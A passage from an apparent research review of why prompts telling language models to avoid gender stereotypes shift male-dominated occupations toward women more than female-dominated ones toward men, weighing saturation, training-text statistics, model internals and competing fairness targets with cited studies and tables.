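In both Gemma families, the instruction-tuned model drifted much further than the base model. A drift of +2.09 multiplies the odds of a woman by about eight, compared with 1.6 for +0.47. Post-training made no such difference in Llama 2, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer post-trains the model. Each average covers only five implicit templates, so the differences within Llama 2 are too small to interpret.

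The imbalance also appears in base models, so it can arise without post-training. On implicit questions, instruction 1 raised the female share of answers for male-dominated jobs in all five base models but didn't raise the male share for female-dominated jobs in any of them. In Gemma-7B, for example, the female share rose from 7.9% to 23.4% for male-dominated jobs, while the male share fell from 24.1% to 22.3% for female-dominated jobs.

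GPT-3's one-way result supports the same conclusion, since the model predates the post-training methods behind today's assistants. But it is weaker evidence than the base models' results, because the version tested, text-davinci-001, had already gone through an early form of instruction tuning.

### Does "fairness" usually mean women in men's fields?

A model could also learn the imbalance from human writing. If most writing about gender equality at work is about women becoming engineers and pilots, and little of it is about men becoming nurses, a model asked to be fair may reproduce that pattern.

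Fulgu and Capraro (2024) proposed a version of this explanation in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*. They wrote 20 pairs of phrases in the style of a primary school child, with spelling mistakes. One phrase in each pair fitted a stereotype about girls and the other a stereotype about boys, such as having a favourite doll or a favourite action figure. Three of the pairs stated the writer's gender, as a check. Fulgu and Capraro asked three OpenAI models to imagine a writer for each phrase and give a name, age and gender, and repeated each request ten times.

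An index measures how far the model's answers are from the stereotype on average. It is 0 if the model always gives the stereotyped gender and 1 if the model always gives the opposite one, with non-binary writers counted as halfway. GPT-4o scored 0.250 for masculine phrases and 0.027 for feminine ones. It named girls as the writers of masculine phrases fairly often but hardly ever named boys as the writers of feminine ones.

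Fulgu and Capraro thought the pattern was too consistent and extreme to come from the original training text alone. They suggested that the models also learned it from human feedback during post-training, which reflected society's greater effort to include women in masculine roles than men in feminine ones. In one check phrase, the writer drew himself as a boy, but GPT-3.5 attributed the phrase to a girl nine times out of ten. When it was asked about this, its explanations mentioned diversity in five of the nine cases. This fits the suggestion, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of the cause, and Fulgu and Capraro did not test a base model.

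In September 2026, Capraro and Edoardo Bolzoni published a repeat of the test, *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*. They gave the same phrases and request to ten models released by nine companies between April 2025 and June 2026. The table combines both studies.

| Model | Masculine phrases | Feminine phrases | Which crossed the stereotype more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.050 | Masculine |
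| GPT-4 | 0.312 | 0.043 | Masculine |
| GPT-4o | 0.250 | 0.027 | Masculine |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.391 | 0.158 | Masculine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.275 | 0.065 | Masculine |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.198 | 0.158 | No significant difference |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.120 | 0.115 | No significant difference |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.085 | 0.075 | No significant difference |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.093 | 0.098 | No significant difference |
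| Microsoft Copilot | 0.135 | 0.160 | No significant difference |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.000 | 0.250 | Feminine |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.038 | 0.315 | Feminine |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.013 | 0.311 | Feminine |

Of the ten newer models, two showed the old pattern, three showed the reverse and five showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs in the first group only if the check phrases are counted. Among OpenAI's models, the imbalance had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

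If a one-sided idea of fairness came from human writing in general, models from different companies should be one-sided in the same direction, since they learn from much of the same text. The three reversals suggest that each company's choices matter a lot. Bolzoni and Capraro can't identify which choices matter, because the companies keep their training data and methods private.

The index also can't separate a lesson about inclusion from a plain habit of imagining girls. With $I_m$ for masculine phrases and $I_f$ for feminine ones, the share of girls among all the imagined writers, counting non-binary writers as half, is

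$$G = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{I_m - I_f}{2}$$

An imbalance in the index is therefore equivalent to an overall majority of girls or boys. The calculated share of girls is 74% for GPT-3.5, 61% for GPT-4o and 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two phrases in a pair also aren't equally strong clues to gender. GPT-4o attributed the phrase about loving the colour blue mostly to girls, but the one about the Superman action figure always to a boy. Plenty of girls like blue, so the first answer barely goes against a stereotype. Only one pair concerned jobs. All three older models always made the child who wanted to be a nurse a girl. GPT-3.5 always made the child who wanted to be a firefighter a girl too, and GPT-4 mostly did, but GPT-4o always chose a boy and so showed no imbalance on this pair.

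These tests cast doubt on the idea that models share a default preference for girls, but they included no debiasing instruction. A model could generate mostly boys without an instruction and still add women when instructed to be fair.

### How people have changed fields

The imbalance is well established among people. In *The gender revolution*, the sociologist Paula England (2010) argued that women had strong incentives to enter male-dominated jobs, while men had little reason to enter female-dominated ones because society still undervalued work done by women. The idea of equality that spread was women's right to move up and enter any job, with no similar push for men to take up nursing or childcare.

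England's account also predicts which male-dominated jobs women enter. She argues that most people still choose a job typical of their gender unless that would stop them from moving up. A working-class woman could move up by becoming a teacher or a nurse, so she had little need to become a plumber. Many middle-class women had mothers who already held the best female-dominated jobs, so moving up meant entering management or a male-dominated profession. The sociologist Leslie McCall (2011) pointed out in a reply that England called these explanations hypotheses rather than well-documented conclusions.

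People's attitudes show a similar imbalance. Across four studies in *Do people care if men don't care about caring* (2019), 754 participants gave more support to bringing women into science, engineering and leadership than to bringing men into healthcare, early education and domestic roles. Lower pay in caring jobs doesn't seem to be the main reason. *Why Do Women Care More & Men Couldn't Care Less* (Schmader and Block, 2025) describes an experiment that presented the same career as mostly male or mostly female and varied the salary. People were less willing to support efforts to attract men into the "female" version, and a higher salary made the difference larger.

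Schmader and Block suggest that people attribute women's absence from engineering to barriers, but men's absence from care work to a lack of interest. Stereotypes about competence and caring have also diverged. By 2018, fewer than 10% of Americans said that women were less competent than men, while about three-quarters said that women were more caring, a share that had grown over five decades. Men held about a third of paid care jobs worldwide over the last decade, and under a quarter in Europe and the Americas.

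Text written by people with these attitudes could easily teach a model that fairness means having women work as engineers. The one-way effect in base models fits this explanation, because those models have learned from text without the later training. But the explanation rests on a guess that training text links fairness with women in male-dominated jobs more often than with men in female-dominated ones, and nobody seems to have counted.

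If this explanation is right, instructions should bring men into paralegal or secretarial work more easily than into nursing or childcare, where the stereotype of the caring woman applies, and women into engineering more easily than into roofing. The published OccuGender results average twenty jobs at a time, so they can't be used to test either prediction.

The profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected without any debiasing instruction offer some support for the second explanation, since women gained ground in professional jobs but not in manual trades. In the Olmo study, a university education doubled the odds that the worker was a woman, even within the same occupation. However, the models that van der Linden and colleagues studied also overrepresented women in jobs that women already dominated, such as nursing and housekeeping, which a lesson about opening male-dominated professions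 to women wouldn't explain.

Explicit questions are a bigger problem for this explanation. When the question asked for a gender outright, instruction 1 produced a drift towards men in all three base models in the drift table: −0.27 in Llama-2-7B, −0.75 in Gemma-7B and −0.80 in Gemma-2-9B. Each model's training text was the same whichever question it received. If the models learned from that text to associate fairness with more women, something about explicit questions must have outweighed that association.

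### Does the wording put women first?

An instruction might cause the imbalance by mentioning women first or by describing women in male-dominated jobs more prominently than men in female-dominated jobs. If so, neutral wording should remove it, and naming men first should reverse it.

In the latest set of six instructions, the first two name no gender and the other four name women before men. The earlier set that Mattern and colleagues gave GPT-3 is more useful here because its third instruction also named no gender: "Assume all genders to work equally distributed in all occupations." The fourth mentioned women in jobs associated with men, then men in jobs associated with women. The table shows GPT-3's answers to implicit questions. It leaves out instructions 5 and 6, under which most answers became neutral.

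| Instruction | Names women or men? | Women in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Drift towards women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.4% | 6.3% | |
| 1 | No | 20.7% | 5.3% | +0.83 |
| 2 | No | 15.4% | 6.1% | +0.51 |
| 3 | No | 30.2% | 2.1% | +1.64 |
| 4 | Women first | 47.1% | 5.4% | +1.37 |

All four instructions brought women into male-dominated jobs more readily than men into female-dominated jobs. Instruction 4 brought in the most women, so its emphasis on women in male-dominated jobs may have helped. But instruction 3 produced a larger drift without naming anyone. Its increase in women was smaller partly because 35% of the answers for male-dominated jobs became neutral, compared with 3% under instruction 4.

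The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different types of question. On implicit questions, instruction 2 increased GPT-3's share of women in male-dominated jobs. On explicit questions, it cut that share from 55.1% to 37.6% and nearly tripled the share of men in female-dominated jobs. An emphasis in the instruction's wording can't explain both results on its own, so the type of question must also matter.

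The direct test would be to swap "women" and "men" in an instruction and change nothing else. No published study of debiasing instructions seems to have done this, though two older experiments varied order in other ways.

*Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023) changed the text used for further training instead of the prompt, replacing gendered words with phrases that included both genders, such as "both women and men". Always putting the female word first reduced bias no more than a random order did. The joining words seemed to matter more. Among the methods compared, using "or" gave the lowest gender score on StereoSet, a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences. These scores combine both directions, so female-first phrases could still have affected male-dominated and female-dominated jobs differently.

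*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) varied the order of 16 worked examples placed before sentences from WinoBias, a pronoun-matching test. Some examples fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. A random order gave the smallest difference in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The difference was larger when all the examples of one kind came last, even when those examples contradicted the stereotypes. Order can therefore affect the answers, but not simply by favoring whatever the prompt mentions last. A list of examples is also very different from two nouns in one sentence.

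Mentioning gender at all may matter more than which gender an instruction names first. In most of the models that Gao and Kreiss tested, mentioning gender changed the measured bias more than adding test-like instructions did, although Llama-3.1-8B was a clear exception. If mentioning gender makes "he" less likely in both groups of jobs, that would help explain why instructions so rarely bring men into female-dominated jobs, and why instructions that name neither women nor men still produce the imbalance.

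This can't be the whole cause either. Their prompts weren't about jobs, and the effect may be weaker when an occupation is already strongly associated with one gender. Sora's videos of nurses and teachers also became more female even though the instruction didn't mention gender.

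## Why do the most male-dominated jobs stay male?

Models' answers for these jobs often start so close to 100% male that even a large shift leaves a male majority. This is the best-supported explanation for explicit questions, where male answers kept their lead in 58 of 60 combinations of model and instruction. Manual trades such as construction and repair work may also respond less than other male-dominated jobs, but the evidence for that comes from post-training, not from debiasing instructions.

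Most of the proposed explanations account for why models strongly associate the most male-dominated jobs with men before an instruction, but they don't predict that the instruction will have little effect.

### Starting close to 100%

Suppose an instruction adds a small amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of a female answer in every job. If $p$ is the male share of gendered answers, that share falls by about

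$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when answers are evenly split but only 0.0099 when 99% are male. The same small push therefore changes the male share about 25 times as much from an even split as from 99%. This effect is called saturation. The table gives exact results for larger pushes.

| Male share at the start | After a push of 1 | After a push of 2 | Push needed for an even split |
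|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 93.1% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 54.9% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 46.2% | 24.0% | 0.8 |

Saturation fits the explicit answers of the Gemma models well. Under instruction 1, Gemma-2-9B's majority answers fell by 3.2 points for male-dominated jobs and 32.0 points for female-dominated jobs. If both groups had shifted by 1.83 in log-odds, the larger of the two shifts, the female share for male-dominated jobs would have reached only 6.5% instead of 4.3%. Nearly all of the difference in percentage points therefore comes from where the two groups started.

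Gemma-7B-Instruct started even closer to zero, with a female share that rounded to 0.0%. Instruction 1 raised that share to only 1.4%, although the odds of a female answer rose at least 28-fold.

The other models mostly fit the same account. In the averages published by Mattern and colleagues, answers for male-dominated jobs shifted further against the stereotype in log-odds (or less far towards it) than answers for female-dominated jobs in 45 of 54 explicit comparisons. The count leaves out Gemma-7B-Instruct because a ratio based on 0.0% is meaningless. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instruction 4 raised the odds of a female answer sixfold for male-dominated jobs but hardly changed the odds for female-dominated jobs. Even after that rise, 91.5% of the model's answers for male-dominated jobs were still male.

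The count is hard to reconcile with the idea that instructions barely affect male-dominated jobs. It doesn't prove that these jobs respond more readily, because an instruction that halved every job's log-odds would also produce the largest shifts in the jobs that started furthest from an even gender split.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because it can make a change look small but can't reverse it, and some instructions made explicit answers for male-dominated jobs even more male. A strong initial male skew also doesn't guarantee that male answers will remain the majority. On implicit questions, Gemma-7B-Instruct started with about 18 male answers for every female one, but gave more female than male answers under instruction 4. The base version of Llama-3-8B started with about seven male answers for every female one, and still gave 61.7% male and 25.1% female answers under the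 same instruction.

Saturation also doesn't explain GPT-3's one-way result on implicit questions, because male-dominated and female-dominated jobs started almost equally far from an even split (2.58 and 2.65 in log-odds). Instruction 4 shifted answers about male-dominated jobs by 2.52 toward an even split. An equal shift for female-dominated jobs would have made about 47% of their gendered answers male, but about 5% were.

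### Which jobs are on the list

Some of the difference in starting positions arises because OccuGender's male-dominated jobs are more skewed than its female-dominated ones. On average, the male-dominated jobs are 94.4% male and the female-dominated jobs are 89.2% female. In log-odds, these are 2.82 and 2.11, a difference of 0.71.

Without an instruction, the ten open models' average explicit answers had log-odds of 2.70 towards men for male-dominated jobs and 1.33 towards women for female-dominated jobs. The male-dominated jobs are also more skewed in the actual workforce than the female-dominated ones, which would account for about half of that difference if the models' log-odds followed the workforce's one for one.

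A fairer comparison would use jobs with similar workforce shares. The two lists overlap enough to make nine pairs whose shares differ by less than one percentage point.

| Male-dominated | Men | Female-dominated | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrician | 98.3% | skincare specialist | 98.2% |
| aircraft mechanic | 96.8% | kindergarten teacher | 96.8% |
| pilot | 94.7% | childcare worker | 94.6% |
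| electrical engineer | 93.0% | secretary | 92.5% |
| truck driver | 92.1% | dental assistant | 92.0% |
| mechanical engineer | 90.6% | school psychologist | 90.4% |
| computer architect | 88.2% | maid | 88.7% |
| taxi driver | 88.0% | therapist | 87.1% |
| police officer | 84.2% | library assistant | 84.2% |

The averages in these pairs are nearly equal, at 91.8% and 91.6%. If the male-dominated jobs in them still kept the larger lead after an instruction, the lopsided list couldn't be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the apparent resistance of male-dominated jobs would be a feature of very lopsided jobs, whichever gender dominates them. Mattern and colleagues publish only averages over twenty jobs, so testing this requires new runs. These would be easy to run because the open models are still available.

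Even if the male-dominated and female-dominated lists were matched on workforce share, they would still differ in the type of work. Twelve of the twenty male-dominated jobs are manual trades and two are driving jobs, while the female-dominated list is mainly care, office and beauty work. A comparison within the male-dominated list could test whether manual work matters. Truck drivers, landscaping workers and repair workers average 93.6% male, and mechanical engineers, electrical engineers and pilots average 92.8%. If an instruction led a model to depict women as engineers and pilots but not as truck drivers and repair workers, workforce share would be unlikely to explain the difference.

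### Tracing jobs through the training text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared a model's answers with its training text. They used OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and Dolma, the public dataset of about three trillion tokens it was trained on. For each of 220 job titles, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. They then collected more than three million responses from the base model and two post-trained versions, using prompts that named a job but no gender.

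Only 28 of the 220 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and the imbalance was much larger in male-dominated fields. Women's share of the gendered words was about 13% for construction jobs, but within about two points of 50% for cleaning and healthcare support. A model trained on such text should link construction workers strongly with men and cleaners only weakly with women. On implicit questions, the OccuGender base models did link male-dominated jobs with men much more strongly than female-dominated jobs with women.

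The counts are rough, because a female word in the same sentence as "plumber" may refer to the plumber's customer. Even so, the base model's answers closely matched the pattern in the counts, though they were usually more male than the text. Women's share of the answers was lower than in Dolma by 7 points for construction and 14 points for installation and repair.

After post-training, women's share rose a great deal in some male-dominated fields and much less in others. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the study's scores of each field's distance from an even split.

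| Field | Dolma text | Base model | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | 12% | 70% |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 13% | 68% |
| Police, fire and security work | 21% | 12% | 50% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 32% |
| Construction | 13% | 7% | 27% |

Saturation can't explain this. Women started with nearly the same share of engineering and repair jobs in the base model (12% and 10%), but became a large majority in engineering and remained a minority in repair. The shift in repair work was only about half as large in log-odds. This is the best available evidence that manual trades respond less than other male-dominated jobs. Gadhia and colleagues also found that carpenters and mechanics stayed mostly male in Olmo 3.

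The training text doesn't obviously explain the difference between fields. In the examples used for supervised finetuning, jobs in computing and mathematics appeared with male words 72% of the time, the highest figure for any field, while jobs in installation and repair appeared slightly more often with female words (52%). Yet after finetuning, women's share was 18 points above its Dolma level in computing and 3 points below it in repair. If models had copied the proportions in the examples, women's share should have risen more in repair.

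The preference data may have contributed to the general rise. Thaler and colleagues found an average imbalance towards men of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so training on these pairs could have discouraged male-heavy text. But they don't report these figures by field, so the data can't show why mechanics changed less than engineers.

The study provides good evidence about where a strong male link comes from, but only a hint about how that link responds when a prompt asks a model to set stereotypes aside, mainly because none of its prompts contained such an instruction. The results also call for caution because the base model completed unfinished sentences while the post-trained models answered questions, and because some fields contain very few job titles. The six under installation and repair include "restaurateur", apparently by mistake.

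### The male default

Another possibility is that people write as if men were the standard kind of person. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested this on more than 630 billion words of web text. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists.

Words for people in general, such as "person" and "someone", were closer to words for men than to words for women, by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Words for men were about equally close to traits that people consider typical of men and of women, while words for women were closer to the traits considered typical of women. People writing in English therefore describe men in all kinds of ways but describe women more often in stereotypical ones.

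A general default towards men could give male-dominated jobs a stronger gender link than female-dominated jobs before any instruction. It would strengthen the link between plumbers and men but weaken the one between nurses and women. This would also fit the base models' weak links between female-dominated jobs and women.

Whether a male default would keep male-dominated jobs male depends on what the instruction does. If the instruction made a model ignore the job completely, the model would answer as it does for a person whose job it doesn't know. A model with a male default would then use "he" for both plumbers and nurses, so male-dominated jobs would stay male and female-dominated jobs would become more male.

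Under instruction 1, Gemma-7B-Instruct came close to a male default on explicit questions, giving mostly male answers for both groups of jobs. But on implicit questions the same instruction shifted its answers towards women, so a single male default can't explain both results. Researchers could measure the default directly by replacing the job with "person" in every template, with and without the instruction.

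### Gender as the exception

Writers also tend to mention a worker's gender only when it is unexpected, as in "female plumber" or "male nurse." A model trained on such text could learn to associate "plumber" on its own with men, even if many of the plumbers in the text are women. The prompts in OccuGender name jobs without a gendered adjective, so this habit could strengthen the initial link between job and gender.

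However, this habit should also strengthen the link between nurses and women, so it could explain a special problem with male-dominated jobs only if it were stronger there. Some English words do treat the male form as standard, as "chairman" does when it refers to a woman. Thaler and colleagues replaced such titles on their list with neutral ones, so their counts don't measure this effect.

It also isn't clear that the habit would make a model resist an instruction. A reminder that many women do jobs associated with men may work by supplying the information that the missing adjective would have given. No published experiment seems to have compared marked and unmarked job titles under a debiasing instruction.

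### Do male words have a stronger pull?

Words associated with women seem to influence models more strongly than words associated with men, so the influence of male-associated words probably doesn't explain why male-dominated jobs stay male. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen used some prompts that linked a person to a gendered thing, such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", and others that only placed the thing nearby, such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store".

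The table shows how far each kind of word moved the log-odds towards its associated gender in four base models, compared with a control sentence.

| Base model | Linked to the person: female words | Linked to the person: male words | Merely nearby: female words | Merely nearby: male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
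| Mistral 7B | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.19 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Female words had the larger effect in every case, but much of the difference may come from the test. In Mistral 7B, even nearby neutral words caused a shift of 0.23 towards women. Subtracting this from the female result and adding it to the male result gives 0.79 and 0.78, which are nearly equal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same correction narrows the gap to 0.83 against 0.64. The female words were also more strongly gendered, scoring 0.073 on a word-embedding measure, compared with 0.038 for the male words.

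The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that male-associated words have a stronger effect than female-associated ones. But it suggests how male-dominated jobs could stay male in longer texts. A story about a plumber will probably mention pipes, tools and building sites, and each could push the next pronoun towards "he" even after an instruction has weakened the effect of the job title. Stories about nurses would have the same problem with "she". OccuGender's prompts are too short to test this, and Chen, West and Gonen didn't include a debiasing instruction.

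### The internal link and the final answer

A debiasing instruction might weaken the link between a job and a gender while the model processes the prompt, or it might leave the link active and only counteract it near the end. No published study seems to have tested which happens, but experiments on related tasks suggest that the link often remains active.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used texts that state a worker's pronoun. One example refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The right answer is "they", but a model could also repeat the most recent pronoun, "she", or follow the stereotype and choose "he". To test for each of these three influences, the researchers copied part of the model's internal activity from one text into another and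 checked whether the answer changed as expected.

All three influences were present. In texts designed to isolate the stereotype, copying the relevant activity produced the predicted pronoun in 38% to 95% of cases across six models. The lowest figure came from a model with only one billion weights and is just above the 33% expected from random guessing. Together, the three influences predicted 91% to 99.5% of the models' answers.

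So the stereotype persists even when the pronoun is clearly stated. A general request to avoid stereotypes gives the model less information than a stated pronoun, so it is unlikely to work better. The activity carrying the stereotype also overlapped heavily with the activity connecting the technician to the stated pronoun, so suppressing one might damage the other.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, examined prompts that tell models to think step by step. In three Qwen models, they measured attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the current one. These prompts made attention to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers more balanced. But small classifiers could still usually predict from a model's internal activity whether it would choose a stereotyped answer, a counter-stereotyped answer or "unknown".

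Pearman and colleagues conclude that the prompting had only a superficial effect, which goes somewhat beyond the classifier results. A model's internal activity must contain some information about the answer it is about to give, whether or not a stereotype produced that answer. Predicting the answer from that activity therefore doesn't show that the original link between gender and stereotype survived. Step-by-step prompting also had mixed effects, generally making prediction less accurate in two of the models and more accurate in the third.

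Behavioural evidence also suggests that prompts and post-training leave much of the original pattern intact. *Bias after Prompting* found that the bias of individual jobs in the base versions of Mistral and Falcon correlated at more than 0.98 with their bias in the instruction-tuned versions, although the overall bias was somewhat weaker after tuning. Gao and Kreiss found that making gender more prominent in a prompt could even reverse a model's bias score, and they warn against mistaking compliance with a prompt for real debiasing.

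Changing the internal link doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a recommendation model's internal representation of gender. The model became less sensitive to gender internally, but its recommendations differed more between genders.

None of these experiments explains why male-dominated jobs in particular would stay male. If a link between a job and a gender survives an instruction, it should keep nurses female as well as plumbers male. An explanation based on model internals would have to show that the link is harder to weaken for male-dominated jobs than for female-dominated ones, and nobody seems to have made that comparison.

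### How well supported is each explanation?

Saturation ranks first among the explanations because it follows from the arithmetic and fits most of the explicit results. The evidence on training text is also good, but it explains why these jobs start out strongly linked to men, not how that link responds to an instruction. The special position of manual trades ranks third. It is the only explanation with evidence of a weaker response that doesn't depend on the starting point, but that evidence comes from a few broad fields in one model family.

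| Rank | Explanation | Strong male link at the start? | Weak response to an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturation | Takes it as given | Yes in percentage points, no in log-odds |
| 2 | Male-heavy training text | Yes, in a direct comparison of text and model | Not predicted |
| 3 | Manual trades respond less | Partly | Plausible from post-training, untested with instructions |
| 4 | A more lopsided list of male-dominated jobs | Perhaps half of the difference between the groups | Only through saturation |
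| 5 | A male default | Plausible | Fits some explicit answers, contradicted by implicit ones |
| 6 | Writers mention gender when it is unexpected | Plausible for both groups | Not clearly predicted, untested |
| 7 | Male words have a stronger pull | Evidence points the other way | Untested |

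## What should a debiasing instruction achieve, and can another method treat both directions equally?

The right target depends on the task. Among the alternatives to instructions, retraining a model towards an explicit 50-50 split has treated both directions most evenly, but only in small, older models. Many studies of other methods report a single combined score, which can't show whether a change was one-sided.

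### Three possible targets

Telling a model not to think in stereotypes doesn't specify what its answers should look like instead.

One option is equal shares, where half of the plumbers and half of the nurses a model describes are women. This treats both groups of jobs alike and avoids suggesting that a job belongs to one gender. It suits invented characters, since a story about a plumber makes no claim about the workforce, but it misleads people who take the output as a description of reality. A split between men and women also leaves out non-binary people. Finally, the target applies to many answers, while a model usually handles each conversation separately, so it can meet the target only by choosing gender at random, and any single user still gets a man or a woman.

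Another option is for the model's output to match the workforce, so that about 98% of the electricians in it are men. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, point out that computer scientists usually treat anything other than an even split as bias, while psychologists regard output that matches reality as accurate. They recommend using real-world shares where facts matter, as in fact-checking and healthcare.

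The healthcare example is a weak argument for guessing a worker's gender. A patient's sex can affect the risk of a disease, but the share of men among electricians doesn't determine the gender of a particular electrician. Developers would also have to choose which country and year to take the statistics from, and their models would keep reproducing any inequality in them.

A model could instead make no assumption, for example by writing "they" for a worker of unknown gender. This matches the information in the prompt, and a model can do it in a single answer. It works less well in fiction, where a cast of characters who are all called "they" would include no visible male nurses or female plumbers. Mattern and colleagues cite research arguing that most debiasing methods go too far and damage useful gender information, so that models get a person's gender wrong even when the prompt states it.

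It seems sensible for a model to use the gender split of each occupation's workforce for questions about the labour market, use an equal split for invented characters, and make no assumption about real people whose gender is unknown. A general instruction to avoid stereotypes doesn't specify which of these applies.

### One set of answers, three verdicts

Suppose a model gives 100 answers about a pilot and 100 about a childcare worker, two jobs with almost equally skewed gender ratios in the US workforce. The answers in this table are invented.

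| | Pilot | Childcare worker |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 94.7% men | 94.6% women |
| Male answers | 46 | 5 |
| Female answers | 46 | 87 |
| Neutral answers | 8 | 8 |
| Equal shares? | Yes: no gap | No: gap of 82 points |
| Matches the workforce? | No: 50% of gendered answers are male | Yes: 94.6% of gendered answers are female |
| No assumption? | No: 92% of answers give a gender | No: 92% of answers give a gender |

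A developer who wanted equal shares of men and women would try to add male childcare workers, while one who wanted to match the actual workforce would leave the childcare workers alone and remove female pilots. GPT-3's one-way change produced answers much like the ones these developers would be correcting, so whether it counts as half a success depends on the target.

Shrestha and Srinivasan scored real models against both equal and workforce shares. They used 225 occupations, counting those with at most 30% women as male-dominated and those with at least 70% as female-dominated, and added a balanced group with 45% to 55%. If $w$ is the target share of women in a job and $p$ is the model's share, their score is

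$$B = \frac{1}{2}\left[w\ln\frac{w}{p} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-p}\right]$$

This score is zero when the model matches the target. With equal shares of men and women as the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged only 0.0008. With actual workforce shares as the target, it scored 0.181 for male-dominated jobs, 0.114 for female-dominated jobs and 0.001 for balanced ones. An exact 50-50 split would score about the same, for example 0.184 on a job that is 90% male. Male-dominated jobs therefore look more biased here mainly because their actual workforces are further from an even split.

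The near-perfect equality score is hard to reconcile with OccuGender, where the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave almost only male answers to explicit questions about male-dominated jobs. The measure probably explains much of the difference. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared whole sentences by the model's loss, which is lower for more probable text. If that loss is averaged over tokens, as it usually is, one gendered word has little influence. In an eight-token sentence, a 9 to 1 preference for "he" would appear as about 57 to 43.

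*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models met neither target when choosing genders for workers. Their choices were closer to the workforce's actual gender split than to an even one, but tended to exaggerate the workforce's imbalance.

### Who is affected when only one direction changes?

If an instruction adds female pilots but no male nurses, the model's text still leaves out men who do care work. A male nurse who asks for a sample biography will probably still get one about a woman. This also affects women, because the text still presents care as their work. Stories without male carers also don't counter the belief, described by Schmader and Block, that men aren't interested in such work.

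A model can write about male nurses without writing about fewer female pilots, so a debiasing instruction doesn't have to prioritize male-dominated jobs. England argues that women have more to gain from entering those jobs than men have from leaving them, but that is a reason to prioritize them when expanding people's opportunities, not when changing a model's text.

A one-way push can also make men a minority in every field while leaving the ranking of jobs as stereotyped as before. Something close to this already happens without an instruction in the stories Chen, Zhan and colleagues collected, where the models often depicted neutral or slightly male jobs, such as lawyer and emergency medical worker, as mostly female. Chen, Zhan and colleagues accept that this may challenge old stereotypes but warn that it may also create new ones and misrepresent the workforce. In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang,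 Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about alignment methods after finding that GPT-4o-mini favoured female subjects in decisions about occupations. In the hiring tests with Japanese CVs, the small advantage for women likewise appeared in both male-dominated and female-dominated roles.

### How a combined score hides an imbalance

A pooled score averages the results for male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. In this invented example, the gap is how many percentage points the usual gender leads by.

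| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Method A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Method B | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Both methods halve the average, but Method B leaves the result for female-dominated jobs unchanged. A score in which opposite errors cancel can be even more misleading, because an overcorrection in one group can offset a worse result in the other.

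*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) has the problem shown in the table. The researchers first tried a prompt asking for male and female characters with equal probability in children's stories, then fine-tuned the model towards parity in each occupation. Their score averages the size of the gap between male and female characters across occupations, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, but it doesn't show which occupations improved.

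### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The simplest way to address both directions is to mention both, as OccuGender's instruction 4 does. That instruction worked relatively well in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On implicit questions, women's share of answers for male-dominated jobs rose from 18.7% to 49.1%, and men's share for female-dominated jobs rose from 9.3% to 12.2%. The increase for women was still about ten times as large as the increase for men.

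A more targeted instruction would give the model only the half that applies, such as a reminder about male nurses when the question concerns a nurse. No published study seems to have tested this. Software would have to recognise the job first, and a story with both a nurse and a plumber would still need both reminders.

Another option is to give the model counter-stereotypical examples. Oba, Kaneko and Bollegala (2023), in *In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models*, placed sentences such as "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist" before the text they tested. They measured bias in three base models with seven billion parameters each, using 262 pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. The bias score was the average log ratio of the two sentences' probabilities. The examples reduced this score more than a plain instruction did, and one to three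 examples worked best.

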